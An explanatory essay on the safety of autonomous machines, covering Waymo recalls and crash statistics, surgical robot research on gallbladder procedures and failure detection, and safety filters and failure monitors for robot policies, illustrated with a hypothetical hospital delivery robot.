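A robotaxi that knows its destination can still mishandle a hazard on the way. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, which The Next Web (2026) places in San Antonio. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, then drove on at reduced speed. The recall covered 3,791 cars whose software might slow down for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road instead of stopping.

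The car had therefore detected the hazard but didn't adjust its trip correctly. Waymo's report gives no cause, and at least two are possible. The software may have underestimated the water's depth, which the surface doesn't show. Or it may have estimated the danger correctly but had no rule for taking another road when the one ahead might be impassable.

A car should slow down for a puddle, but slowing down doesn't make deep water passable. If the software can't distinguish the two, it should weigh a detour against the risk of driving in, just as the hospital robot weighs asking a question against running the wrong errand. The San Antonio car had no passenger to delay, so a detour would have had little downside.

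Stopping in the lane is also risky on a road that fast, so the best time to respond is before the last junction ahead of the flood. Waymo's first measure was similar. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. This narrowed the operating domain without requiring the car to judge the water's depth, but it protects only against floods that Waymo anticipates. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. Engineers can simulate floods with tools such as the Waymo World Model, but they still have to specify how the car should respond.

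A hospital robot moving a loaded trolley would make the same mistake if it detected a spill and only slowed down, because the trolley shouldn't cross that floor at any speed.

### School buses and roadworks

The school-bus failures began with a change to a prediction model. Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), also written by Waymo, the feature caused no such failures until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted others' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a stopped school bus as obstructing it, and the car would drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

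Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It reported 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. But NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes a letter from the Austin school district that describes a car passing a bus while a student was still in the road.

Incidents continued after the fix. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, is examining two that happened in Austin in January 2026. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since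 March.

The timing doesn't show that the fix was useless. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and nearly twelve months passed between the fix and the query. At a constant monthly rate, about 85 per cent of the incidents would have come after the fix. But the fix should have ended the passing of school buses, and it didn't.

Waymo had similar trouble with roadworks. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. All the affected cars had new software by 29 June. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another closed construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic.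 Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended its freeway rides in every market.

In the school-bus case, and in at least some of the roadworks cases, the software put a sensible aim ahead of a more important one. Engineers can test for this by creating scenes in which two rules conflict and checking which one the vehicle follows. They need to repeat the tests after every update to the prediction model, even if the rules haven't changed.

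### When every car stops at once

Some Waymo cars shut down during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists this among the company's software struggles. Stopping at dark traffic lights may be reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but in a power cut many cars face the same problem at once, and a row of stationary cars can block a junction for an ambulance.

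An engineer who assumes that cars fail independently will badly underestimate the risk of many getting stuck at once. If each of 200 cars has a one in a thousand chance of being stuck at a given moment, independent failures would almost never leave even five stuck at the same time. But a power cut can leave dozens stuck, and the chance of a power cut depends on the electricity supply. Testing one car at a time won't reveal the problem either, because each car may behave acceptably on its own.

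### Incidents and crash rates

These cases don't show how often Waymo's cars crash compared with human drivers. Incidents can rise simply because the company puts more cars on the road. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo cars tripled in a year, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found from federal data that the number per million miles is falling.

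Waymo claims 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) also reports a claimed 82 per cent reduction in crashes with any injury. These figures compare crashes per mile driven with nobody at the wheel with an estimated rate for human drivers. The comparison is fair only if both rates cover similar roads and count injuries in the same way, and if it allows for minor crashes that human drivers never report.

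These are Waymo's own figures, though NPR cites two outside analyses, by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, that support the claim that its cars are safer. The amount of driving behind the figures has also grown. Qu and colleagues cite a published 2024 comparison based on 7.1 million miles. By July 2025, Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles and were adding two million a week, according to NHTSA figures in the NPR report.

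Serious crashes are so rare that even 100 million miles of driving can leave a wide margin of error. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over that distance and robotaxis had two (these numbers are invented). That is a 90 per cent reduction, but if crashes occur at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 64 to 99 per cent. The robotaxis would very probably be safer than human drivers, but by an uncertain amount.

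The injury rate can be low despite the events in the recall reports, because neither the San Antonio car nor the cars that passed school buses injured anyone. School bus violations are better measured per encounter with a stopped school bus, since a car can break the rule only then. A rate per mile would be misleading. The 12 citations came in about seven weeks, or roughly 14 million miles, which is less than one per million miles. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include those rates.

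A hospital should ask for both kinds of evidence. The number of collisions per thousand trips would show whether the robot is safe on average, while tests of specific encounters, such as a patient crossing with a walking frame, could reveal a fault that is not visible in the average.

### Crowded corridors

People in a corridor don't keep to lanes, and they change direction faster than cars. The robot moves slowly enough to stop in a short distance, which makes waiting safer than it is on a road, but too much waiting defeats the errand. Suppose it has to cross a busy corridor and won't start until it predicts a gap of T seconds. If people pass at random, at an average of λ a second, the average wait is:

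w = (e^(λT) − 1 − λT) / λ

If the robot needs a gap of eight seconds, it waits about 9 seconds when ten people pass each minute and about 99 seconds when thirty do. The longer wait would add well over half to the 158-second trip with all 120 kg of cylinders.

In practice, people slow down or step aside when a robot edges forward. If that makes a four-second gap sufficient, the wait with thirty people a minute falls back to about 9 seconds. But someone, such as a porter walking backwards with a bed, may not react. The robot can safely test whether people will give way by starting at 0.3 metres a second. Even fully loaded, it can then stop within about 9 cm, including the distance it travels while reacting, so it doesn't have to rely on its prediction.

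The school-bus fault could easily recur indoors. A robot waiting for a patient in a wheelchair to cross might predict that waiting will block a porter behind it, and move off to let the porter pass. The rule to wait for the patient has to take priority over the rule against blocking others.

The robot also needs a model of where it may stop. It shouldn't wait in a lift doorway or a fire door, or block an emergency team's route. If a fire alarm or a network failure stops every robot at once, a bed must still be able to get past, and the hospital can check this only by stopping the whole fleet in a drill.

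## Working in surgery and patient care

Suppose the robot has brought the cylinders to ward 4, and a nurse asks it to help the patient in bed 2 walk to her chair. The patient has a broken left leg and must not put weight on it until the bone heals. The chair is two metres away, the floor is dry and a dressing gown covers the leg. The robot could understand the request, predict her movements correctly, get her to the chair and still injure her. The same walk might be part of the treatment for the patient in bed 3, who is recovering from pneumonia.

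A broken bone is a hidden property, like the weight of a closed cylinder. But the robot can't learn about it from a gentle trial, because the trial would be a step on the broken leg, which the robot has to prevent. It has to get this information from the patient's record or the staff.

When a person stands still on both feet, the left foot carries a mass of:

m = M · x / d

Here M is the person's mass, d is the distance between the feet, and x is the sideways distance from the right foot to the centre of mass. If a 70 kg patient stands evenly with her feet 30 cm apart, each foot carries 35 kg. Doctors allow some patients to put part of their weight on an injured leg. If her left leg is broken and the limit is 20 kg, her centre of mass has to stay within 8.6 cm of her right foot. If the limit is zero, it has to stay directly above that foot. She then can't take an ordinary step, because lifting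 her right foot would put all 70 kg on the broken leg.

The planner therefore needs the limit before it chooses a movement. The robot also has to confirm that the record belongs to this patient and is up to date. If the record lists no limit, she may have no restriction, or her restriction may not have been entered yet, so the robot should ask.

### Predicting a body as well as a picture

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Towards World Models in Biomedical Research*, describe a world model for medicine with three probability distributions:

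p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ, c)

p(oₜ₊₁ | zₜ₊₁, c)

p(yₜ₊₁ | zₜ₊₁, c)

Here z is the state of the body, a is an action or treatment, and c is the context. The model has to infer z from incomplete observations. It predicts the next state, then what the sensors will show (o) and an outcome such as an adverse event (y). For the patient in bed 2, o might be a video of her sitting in the chair, and y might be whether the broken bone has moved. A model that predicts only video has no y, so its training doesn't penalise it for missing the injury.

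Surgery makes the predictions harder because tissue stretches, tears and bleeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tissue tears at 3 newtons, and that pulling it aside by 10 mm takes 1 newton in one patient but 5 newtons in another, whose tissue is scarred. A policy that outputs only positions would make the same movement in both patients and tear the second one's tissue. Bleeding then hides the tear from the endoscope, the robot's camera inside the body. It also lowers the patient's blood pressure, which the anaesthetist can see on a monitor but the robot can't see through the endoscope.

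### A surgical robot that gives itself instructions

In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the instructions come from the robot's own software. The system performed two parts of a gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the tubes that connect the organ to the body. It used the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a research version of a robot that surgeons normally operate by hand.

The project page, *SRT-H* (2025), explains how language connects two policies:

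1. A high-level policy produces a task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that shows whether a correction is necessary.
2. The software passes the corrective instruction to a low-level policy if the flag is on, and the task instruction if it is off.
3. The low-level policy turns that one instruction into movements.

Engineers can read these instructions, and a surgeon could replace one by speaking. The researchers trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations using more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some demonstrations, the person collecting the data deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then showed how to recover.

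The robot completed the work without human help on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which it had trained on. Eight successes in a row would still happen about 6 per cent of the time if the true success rate were 70 per cent. ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure, so the perfect score reflects good recovery more than accurate first attempts. In one video, the clip applier reaches for both tubes, and the high-level policy redirects it to one. Such a correction works only if it comes before the clip closes or the scissors cut. According to the project page, the aim is recovery from "small, non-critical mistakes".

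GDN Online reports that the gallbladders and livers had already been removed from the animals, which makes the experiments ex vivo. The organs didn't move with breathing or a heartbeat, and cutting the wrong tube couldn't cause dangerous bleeding. When the researchers added red dye to imitate blood, the robot still performed well, even though it hadn't trained on that appearance. The dye changed how the scene looked, but it didn't reproduce blood flowing from a cut or the drop in blood pressure that bleeding can cause.

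ZME Science quotes Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, calling the work "really a full procedure". The abstract's term, "step-level autonomy", is more accurate, because operating on a patient also involves opening and closing the abdomen and responding to changes in the patient's condition. The published examples of instructions concern tools and positions, so a robot could follow them and place a clip perfectly when a surgeon would have stopped the operation.

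### Testing surgical policies inside a world model

Testing a surgical policy on a real robot is slow, because someone has to prepare tissue and reset the scene after every attempt. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson et al., 2025) therefore uses a video model to stand in for the robot and the tissue. It trains separate versions of Cosmos-Predict2, a general video model with 2 billion parameters, on two sets of recordings. One has 3,036 recordings (about 13 hours) of work with needles and thread on a practice pad, including failures. The other has 16,506 recordings (about 18 hours) of pig gallbladder surgery, with successes and recoveries but no failures.

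To test a policy, the software repeats four steps:

1. It gives the policy a camera image, starting with the first frame of a real trial.
2. The policy outputs a series of movements.
3. The world model predicts the next 12 frames, which cover 1.2 seconds.
4. The last predicted frame becomes the policy's next camera image.

A test on the practice pad can run for 750 or 1,000 frames, so the software may repeat the loop more than 80 times without a new observation. Errors can build up over those repetitions.

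Zbinden and colleagues tested half-trained and fully trained versions of three VLAs on four tasks. Each version made ten attempts per task on the real robot. The world model then generated three videos from each of the same ten opening frames. The table shows the correlation between the simulated and real success rates, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Task | Full training data | Without failures in the data |
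|---|---|---|
| Pass the needle between grippers | 0.468 | 0.313 |
| Push the needle through the pad | 0.716 | 0.533 |
| Tie a knot | 0.840 | 0.922 |
| Pick up the needle | 0.806 | 0.701 |

With the full data, the correlation across all tasks together was 0.718. This may partly reflect some tasks being harder than others for every policy, which is easier to predict than which policy is best. Each task has only six points, so its correlation must exceed 0.811 to be statistically significant. With the full data, only the correlation for knot tying does.

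The world model also overestimated success by 14 percentage points on average. Some of its videos showed a needle snapping into a gripper that had missed it. Without failures in the training data, the overestimate grew to 32.5 points. That increase is large and clear, although the knot-tying figures contradict the text's claim that leaving out failures made every result worse. A developer could use this model to decide which policies to try first on the real robot, but not to estimate how often a policy would fail.

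For the pig tissue tests, the researchers used a version of SRT-H without wrist cameras. It succeeded in seven of nine attempts on the real robot and eight of nine in the world model. The paper describes these results as almost identical, but a model that always predicted success would have been off by two attempts instead of one. This version of the world model also had no failed attempts in its training data, which had more than doubled the overestimate on the practice pad.

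### A world model that controls the instruments

In *Surgical WAM*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a world-action model to move surgical instruments. Like DreamZero, the model predicts images and actions in one network. It first learns from surgical video without recorded movements, which is relatively cheap to collect, and then from 10,000 simulated demonstrations that include the movements. When it runs, it predicts 16 movements and the images that should follow, makes the first four movements, and predicts again from a new image.

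The table gives success rates in per cent over 100 simulated attempts per task. The first two columns compare the same network with and without the surgical video.

| Task | Without surgical video | With surgical video | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a needle | 96 | 99 | 8 |
| Move an object between pegs | 66 | 86 | 36 |
| Regrasp a needle with two arms | 50 | 62 | 12 |
| Move an object between pegs with two arms | 42 | 64 | 33 |

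Surgical video raised the average from 63.5 to 77.8 per cent, but how much it helps depends on when training stops. In a further test, the version with surgical video scored 86 per cent after 80,000 training steps but 34 per cent after 120,000. The version without it kept improving and reached 79 per cent after 160,000. The best results of the two versions differ by only 7 points, which could be chance. The extra video therefore shortened training, but it's less clear that it produced a better policy.

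These tasks also involve rigid needles, pegs and blocks, so the scores don't show whether the model can predict how tissue stretches or bleeds. Bao and colleagues report the same trend with recordings from a real robot and conclude that the benefit isn't an artefact of simulation. But they give no success rates for that test and don't compare the predicted images with real ones. The software discards the predicted images once it has the movements, so a surgeon can't check them.

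### Detecting that something has gone wrong

A world model can also check, after a movement, whether the result was normal. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents FoMo-FD, a detector that learns only from successful demonstrations. Its network learns to turn random numbers from a bell curve into compressed versions of plausible future images, based on the last four images and the robot's next four commands.

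To check a real image, the detector runs this process backwards and recovers the numbers that would have produced it. If the image follows normally from what came before, they should look like ordinary draws from the bell curve. If it doesn't, they tend to be unusually large. The score is the sum of their squares:

r = ε₁² + ε₂² + … + εₙ²

Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold with the same conformal method as KnowNo. With 19 successful runs and an accepted false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is the highest score from those runs. The method limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many failures the detector will catch.

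The evaluation used 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones across four tasks, two simulated and two on a real dVRK with synthetic tissue. The table also includes other ways to detect failures.

| Method | Camera | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD | Wrist | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| FoMo-FD | Fixed | 46.2% | 0% |
| FoMo-FD without the robot's commands | Wrist | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| Prediction error of the same world model | Wrist | 19.7% | 7.5% |
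| Uncertainty of the same world model | Wrist | 4.1% | 0% |
| Vision-language model | Wrist | 17.8% | 16.2% |

The world model's uncertainty was almost useless here, because it measures how widely the model's forecasts vary, and very similar forecasts can still be wrong. The camera's position also matters. FoMo-FD missed more than half of the failures from a fixed viewpoint.

The researchers caused 230 of the failures, for example by making the gripper open or painting blood droplets onto the image. The other 90 were the policy's own mistakes, and the wrist-camera detector caught 87.8 per cent of those. In separate runs without interference, the policies failed 21 times out of 80. If both rates held in practice, about 3 per cent of all runs would fail without an alarm.

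FoMo-FD's alarms came an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began. An instrument moving at 10 mm a second would travel about 1 cm in that time, which could be enough to damage a blood vessel. FoMo-FD doesn't plan a recovery, so a surgeon would have to take over.

### How close the tests came to a patient

In *Medical world models in healthcare*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) separate what a model can do from how well clinical evidence supports its use. They screened 1,455 records and found only 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model. Most studies in the field used past data, covered a single task or took place before any clinical testing. They say stronger clinical claims require tests on outside data, then studies that follow patients forward in time at several hospitals.

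The surgical experiments can be sorted by how closely their conditions resembled an operation on a patient.

| Setting | Evidence | Main things missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Surgical WAM's success rates, half of FoMo-FD's tasks | Real instruments and tissue |
| Laboratory bench | Cosmos-Surg-dVRK on the practice pad, the rest of FoMo-FD's tasks | Natural tissue and differences between bodies |
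| Organs from dead animals | SRT-H, Cosmos-Surg-dVRK's nine attempts | Breathing, blood flow and bleeding |
| Living animals | STAR | Human anatomy and disease |

STAR is an older robot that can stitch soft tissue, and heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently* reports that it operated on a living animal in 2022. It relied on separate components for tracking, planning and control, so its success doesn't show that a learned policy such as SRT-H would cope with a living body. None of the results in the table comes from a human patient. (Approval as a medical device is a separate matter.)

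### Waiting for evidence before acting

A robot that assists a surgeon also has to follow what the people in the room are doing, and it may misjudge how far they have got. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAssist*, designed a planner that keeps the human steps and the robot's tasks in separate lists. Each human step comes with a test for whether it has happened, such as the surgeon confirming it aloud or a camera detecting it. A robot task can depend on several steps, and the planner computes:

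g = τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ

Each τ is 1 if evidence confirms its step and 0 if it doesn't, so g is 1 only when every step has been confirmed. Until then, the robot waits. For example, it is not allowed to hand over instruments or gauze until it has evidence that someone has finished disinfecting the patient.

The planner also predicts what the surgeon will do next, but it never treats a prediction as evidence. A prediction can only prompt the robot to prepare, for instance by fetching an instrument early. If later evidence contradicts a confirmed step, the planner withdraws the confirmation and revises the tasks that depended on it. The robot checks physical conditions separately, such as whether it is holding the right object.

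The same rule would suit the oxygen errand. The robot could drive to a cylinder as soon as the nurse asks, but it shouldn't pick the cylinder up until a camera or a nurse has confirmed that the tube is disconnected. Predicting that the patient has probably finished with the cylinder wouldn't be enough.

Jia and colleagues tested the system on a Unitree G1 humanoid in a mock operating room. They compared it with a fixed program and with an AI planner that had the same skills but no separate lists or evidence rule.

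| Test | RoboAssist | AI planner without separate lists | Fixed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver one object | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Deliver several objects in order | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Change the order partway through | 13 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The differences between RoboAssist and the other AI planner are too small to be reliable. A version that kept the lists and the evidence rule but replanned every unfinished task succeeded in 11 of 16 trials when the order changed. That version needed 3.6 seconds to revise its plan, while RoboAssist, which replaces only the affected tasks, needed 1.2. None of these tests isolates the evidence rule. A better test would give the robot false or missing evidence, such as a surgeon who appears to be ready but isn't, and count how often it acts too soon.

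RoboAssist also monitors for danger. Its force sensors triggered a response in about 20 milliseconds, while its vision-language model took 4.8 seconds. These times aren't directly comparable because they are measured from different events. But a hand moving at 0.2 metres a second would travel nearly a metre in 4.8 seconds.

### Deliveries and medicines

On a ward, delivery is the simplest kind of help because the robot doesn't have to touch the patient. Besides reaching the right bed, the robot needs evidence that the right person received the item and, for a medicine, that the patient took it.

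Suppose a hospital's robots deliver 400 doses a day, and one patient in 200 has changed beds since the last update to the record. If the robots go by bed number alone, two doses a day will reach the wrong patient. A wristband scan that catches 99 per cent of these mistakes would reduce that to about one wrong dose every 50 days. The scan helps much less if the mistake is in the prescription, because it can match the right patient to the wrong medicine. (These rates are invented.)

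Oxygen is a medicine too, and while more of it helps many patients who are short of it, it can cause a dangerous build-up of carbon dioxide in some people with chronic lung disease. If a nurse tells the robot to turn up the flow, the robot can't judge the request from the nurse's words or the patient's appearance, so it should check the request against the patient's prescription. If the two conflict, it should keep the current flow running and call a clinician at once, because the prescription may be out of date and waiting could also harm the patient.

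The experiments with SRT-H, RoboAssist and the surgical world models didn't involve giving medicine to patients or moving them, so their success rates can't replace trials of either task. The oxygen incidents reported to NHS England can't replace such trials either, because those incidents involved staff. Before buying a delivery robot, a hospital should ask for records of late, missed and wrong deliveries on working wards, as well as the share of trips completed.

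### Moving a patient

If the patient in bed 2 could put only 20 kg on her left leg, a robot supporting her would have to carry at least 50 kg whenever she lifted her right foot. That is about twice the 24 kg of kettlebells that HEFT's humanoid carried. Unlike a kettlebell, a patient may also lean, grab the robot or faint.

Measuring the force on the robot's arms wouldn't be enough to protect her. When she is standing still:

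M = m(left leg) + m(right leg) + m(robot)

Suppose a robot is supporting a patient with a broken leg, and the weight it carries drops from 50 kg to 20 kg. She may have shifted 30 kg onto her good leg, which is safe, or onto her broken one. The load on the robot's arms would be the same in both cases, so the robot needs a separate measurement to tell them apart, such as one from a pressure sensor in one of her shoes.

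Her condition can also change during the move. Some people's blood pressure falls after they stand up, and they may feel well for a while before they become dizzy. A two-second forecast, like the one in the driving experiments, could miss this. The robot should let her sit on the edge of the bed first, ask how she feels, and have a nurse nearby.

Stopping isn't always safe either. When RoboAssist's force or joint sensors detect a fault, the robot stops and stays still until a person releases it. That is sensible when it is carrying a tray of instruments, but if it froze while the patient was halfway out of bed, she would have to hold on to its arms or put her left foot down.

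## Limiting the harm when the model is wrong

A robot that freezes while a patient is halfway out of bed has detected a fault but has nothing safe to do next. Builders therefore divide protection among several layers. On the oxygen errand, they act in this order:

1. Limits on where and when the robot works. The hospital might forbid loaded trips while cleaners are mopping the corridor.
2. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs, which raises an alarm when the sensor readings or the model's internal signals differ too much from those in training.
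3. A safety filter, which checks each proposed action and alters or blocks those that break a stated limit.
4. A fallback controller, which takes over after an alarm or when the filter finds no acceptable motion. It might brake, or lower a cylinder to the floor.
5. A person whom the robot can call.

In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando argues that a VLA's output should be treated as a proposal, and that the robot's low-level controllers should keep the final power to stop the robot. Each proposal would state its preconditions, speed and force limits, a fallback and an expiry time, such as 500 milliseconds. The expiry time matters because a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers 75 cm in half a second. Ando gives no test results, so evidence for each safeguard has to come from other work.

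### Keeping enough room to stop

A simple safety filter for a moving robot calculates this margin:

h = d − v² / (2a)

Here d is the distance to the nearest person, v is the robot's speed and a is the deceleration its brakes can achieve. The filter allows only motions that keep h positive. Suppose the robot is 0.6 metres from a person, moving at 1.5 metres a second, and a is 2.5 metres per second squared. It needs 0.45 metres to stop, so h is 0.15 metres.

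If the filter acted only when the margin reached zero, it would switch abruptly to full braking. A control barrier function avoids this by limiting how fast the margin may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The number α sets how late the filter may act. For a robot heading straight at someone who is standing still, the rule limits the acceleration u:

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

With α = 10 per second and a margin of 0.15 metres, the acceleration limit is zero. If the policy's command would increase the speed, the filter holds the speed steady, which is the smallest change that satisfies the rule. At the same speed with a margin of 0.05 metres, the robot has to brake at 1.7 metres per second squared or more, and with no margin left, at the full 2.5.

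Suppose the robot is carrying 120 kg of cylinders, which cuts its true deceleration to 1.0 m/s². The true margin is −0.53 metres, but a filter that still uses 2.5 m/s² calculates +0.15 metres and lets the robot continue. Even if the robot brakes fully at that moment, it hits the person at about 1 metre a second. The filter's code has no bug, and a proof of its safety would still be valid for a robot that brakes at 2.5 m/s². With the correct value, the filter would have limited the speed to 1.1 metres a second at that distance.

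The formula also assumes the person is standing still. Someone walking towards the robot at 0.5 metres a second covers 30 cm, twice the margin, in the 0.6 seconds the empty robot needs to stop.

### Filters on VLA policies

A robot arm needs several safety margins, because its forearm can knock something over even when its gripper is clear. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) models the gripper, wrist and forearm as five ellipsoids and the hazard as another. At the start of each task, a vision-language model identifies the hazard and a detector locates it. The filter then tracks the hazard by camera and corrects commands from the policy π0.5 when necessary. Each correction takes about 2 milliseconds.

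In simulation, the filter cut the share of runs in which the hazard was disturbed from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent, where a shift of 1 mm counted as a disturbance. The share in which the robot itself touched the hazard fell from 53.9 to 13.2 per cent. Task success barely changed, at 62.9 per cent without the filter and 61.4 per cent with it. In tests on a real arm, the arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and 3 of 16 with it. It completed 13 placements without the filter and 11 with it.

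Better perception would prevent only some of the remaining collisions. When the hazard moved furthest, the filter cut collisions from 46.0 to 22.4 per cent, and giving it the hazard's exact shape and motion reduced them only to 18.4 per cent. Other weaknesses could account for the rest. The elbow and upper arm have no protection, and when the filter finds no safe command, it lets the original command through. In 6 of 624 runs, it guarded the wrong object because the vision-language model had misidentified the hazard. Agarwal says the mathematical guarantee requires a stationary hazard and exact measurements, and treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result.

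The filter can also disrupt the policy. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that corrections can push a robot into situations its demonstrations didn't cover, and uses more varied demonstrations to prepare it. In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, the share of runs that avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.5 to 21.9 per cent when the filter guarded the whole set of links. Most of those runs would presumably have ended in a collision without the filter, but on the oxygen errand they would still be missed deliveries.

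### Filters inside a learned world model

Nobody has a simple distance formula for spilling a drink or toppling a stack. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) instead learns the margin inside a world model that compresses images into a code z. A classifier ℓ(z) is negative when the code represents a failure. The safety value V looks further ahead:

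V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

Here z′ is the predicted code after action a. V is the worst score on the best path the robot can still take, so a negative V means the model predicts a failure whatever the robot does. The filter accepts the policy's action if V(z′) is above a small threshold. Otherwise it switches to a fallback policy that picks the action with the highest V.

All of this depends on the world model's predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows a simulated car driving into a danger zone that was missing from the training data. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The paper's filter, UNISafe, trains an ensemble of predictors and treats strong disagreement among them as a failure that the robot must avoid. In a test with a simulated arm, the task was to pull the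 middle block from a stack of three. The arm failed in 41 per cent of runs with no filter, 30 per cent with the earlier filter and 20 per cent with UNISafe. UNISafe also overrode 38 per cent of the policy's actions, compared with 7 per cent for the earlier filter, and left 8 per cent of runs unfinished, compared with 1 per cent.

An ensemble can agree on a wrong answer. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery patch that made a simulated car go 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's predictors continued to agree until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter measures the error directly:

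1. It compares the code that the model predicted with the code from the new image.
2. It turns recent errors into a radius around the next prediction.
3. It searches within that radius for the lowest safety value.
4. It hands control to the fallback policy if that value is too low.

The tests comprised 480 runs on a real arm, which replayed recorded movements to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the model received out-of-date images, the new filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of the three older filters. It takes about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others, and has no formal safety guarantee.

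Comparing predicted with measured motion reveals an error only after it has occurred. If a robot carrying 120 kg braked for a tenth of a second, its model would predict that it slows from 1.5 to 1.25 metres a second, but the robot would measure a speed of 1.40. That measurement would be useful, but it would come too late if a person were 0.6 metres away. The robot should therefore test its brakes in an empty space just after loading.

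### When a filter refuses safe actions

A filter can reduce failures by blocking actions the robot needs for its task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a filter that prevented a bag from spilling but also stopped the robot from lifting it. The paper attributes this to the sudden switch to a fallback and argues for smaller, smoother corrections.

A filter's refusals also depend on what the compressed code contains. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested filters in a simulated maze that a ball had to cross, with a block in a different place each time. They used the conformal method described earlier to set every filter to accept about 2 per cent of dangerous actions. One filter used the planner's own code, another used a code also trained on safety labels, and a third had a separate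 encoder trained only on those labels. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Filter | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block accepted | Goals reached | Runs that touched a wall | Runs that touched the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 72 | 37 | 11 |
| Planner's code | 30 | 15.3 | 39 | 1 | 3 |
| Planner's code with safety labels | 32 | 11.6 | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate safety encoder | 16 | 2.9 | 72 | 6 | 1 |

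The planner's code didn't record the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, its filter gave both scenes in every pair the same answer. It still met the 2 per cent target overall, because it could avoid the walls using the ball's position and speed. As with the instructions about patients, meeting the average target hid a much higher error rate in one group.

These results come from one small maze. The calibration also used random actions, and the filter may wrongly accept a larger share of the actions a planner chooses.

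### Alarms during a task

A failure monitor checks a robot's whole task for signs of failure. Builders usually set its alarm threshold from successful runs, as with the surgical detector FoMo-FD. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that the resulting limit on false alarms holds only if new runs resemble the old ones. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two detectors and raises an alarm if either fires. This catches more failures, but if each detector wrongly fires in 5 per cent of good runs, the pair may raise false alarms in up to 10 per cent.

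Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a monitor to predict failures from the internal signals of a vision-language-action model. They used only signals from before each failure, because later ones reflect a run that has already failed. The monitor adds less than a millisecond per step. They set its threshold to limit both false alarms and failures caught too late. On familiar tasks, both targets were met whenever calibration produced a usable threshold. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm target was met in only 40 to 86 per cent of cases, compared with at most 21 per cent for rival monitors. The abstract applies the 86 per cent figure to missed failures too, but the paper's list of contributions applies it only to false alarms.

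An accurate alarm can still be useless. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved a simulated robot's state throughout each run, then restored it to test what different responses would have achieved. One monitor raised an alarm when the robot's hand had stopped making progress. The table shows its results with two VLAs when each alarm made the robot stop and start again.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
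|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures caught | 87.9% | 51.9% |
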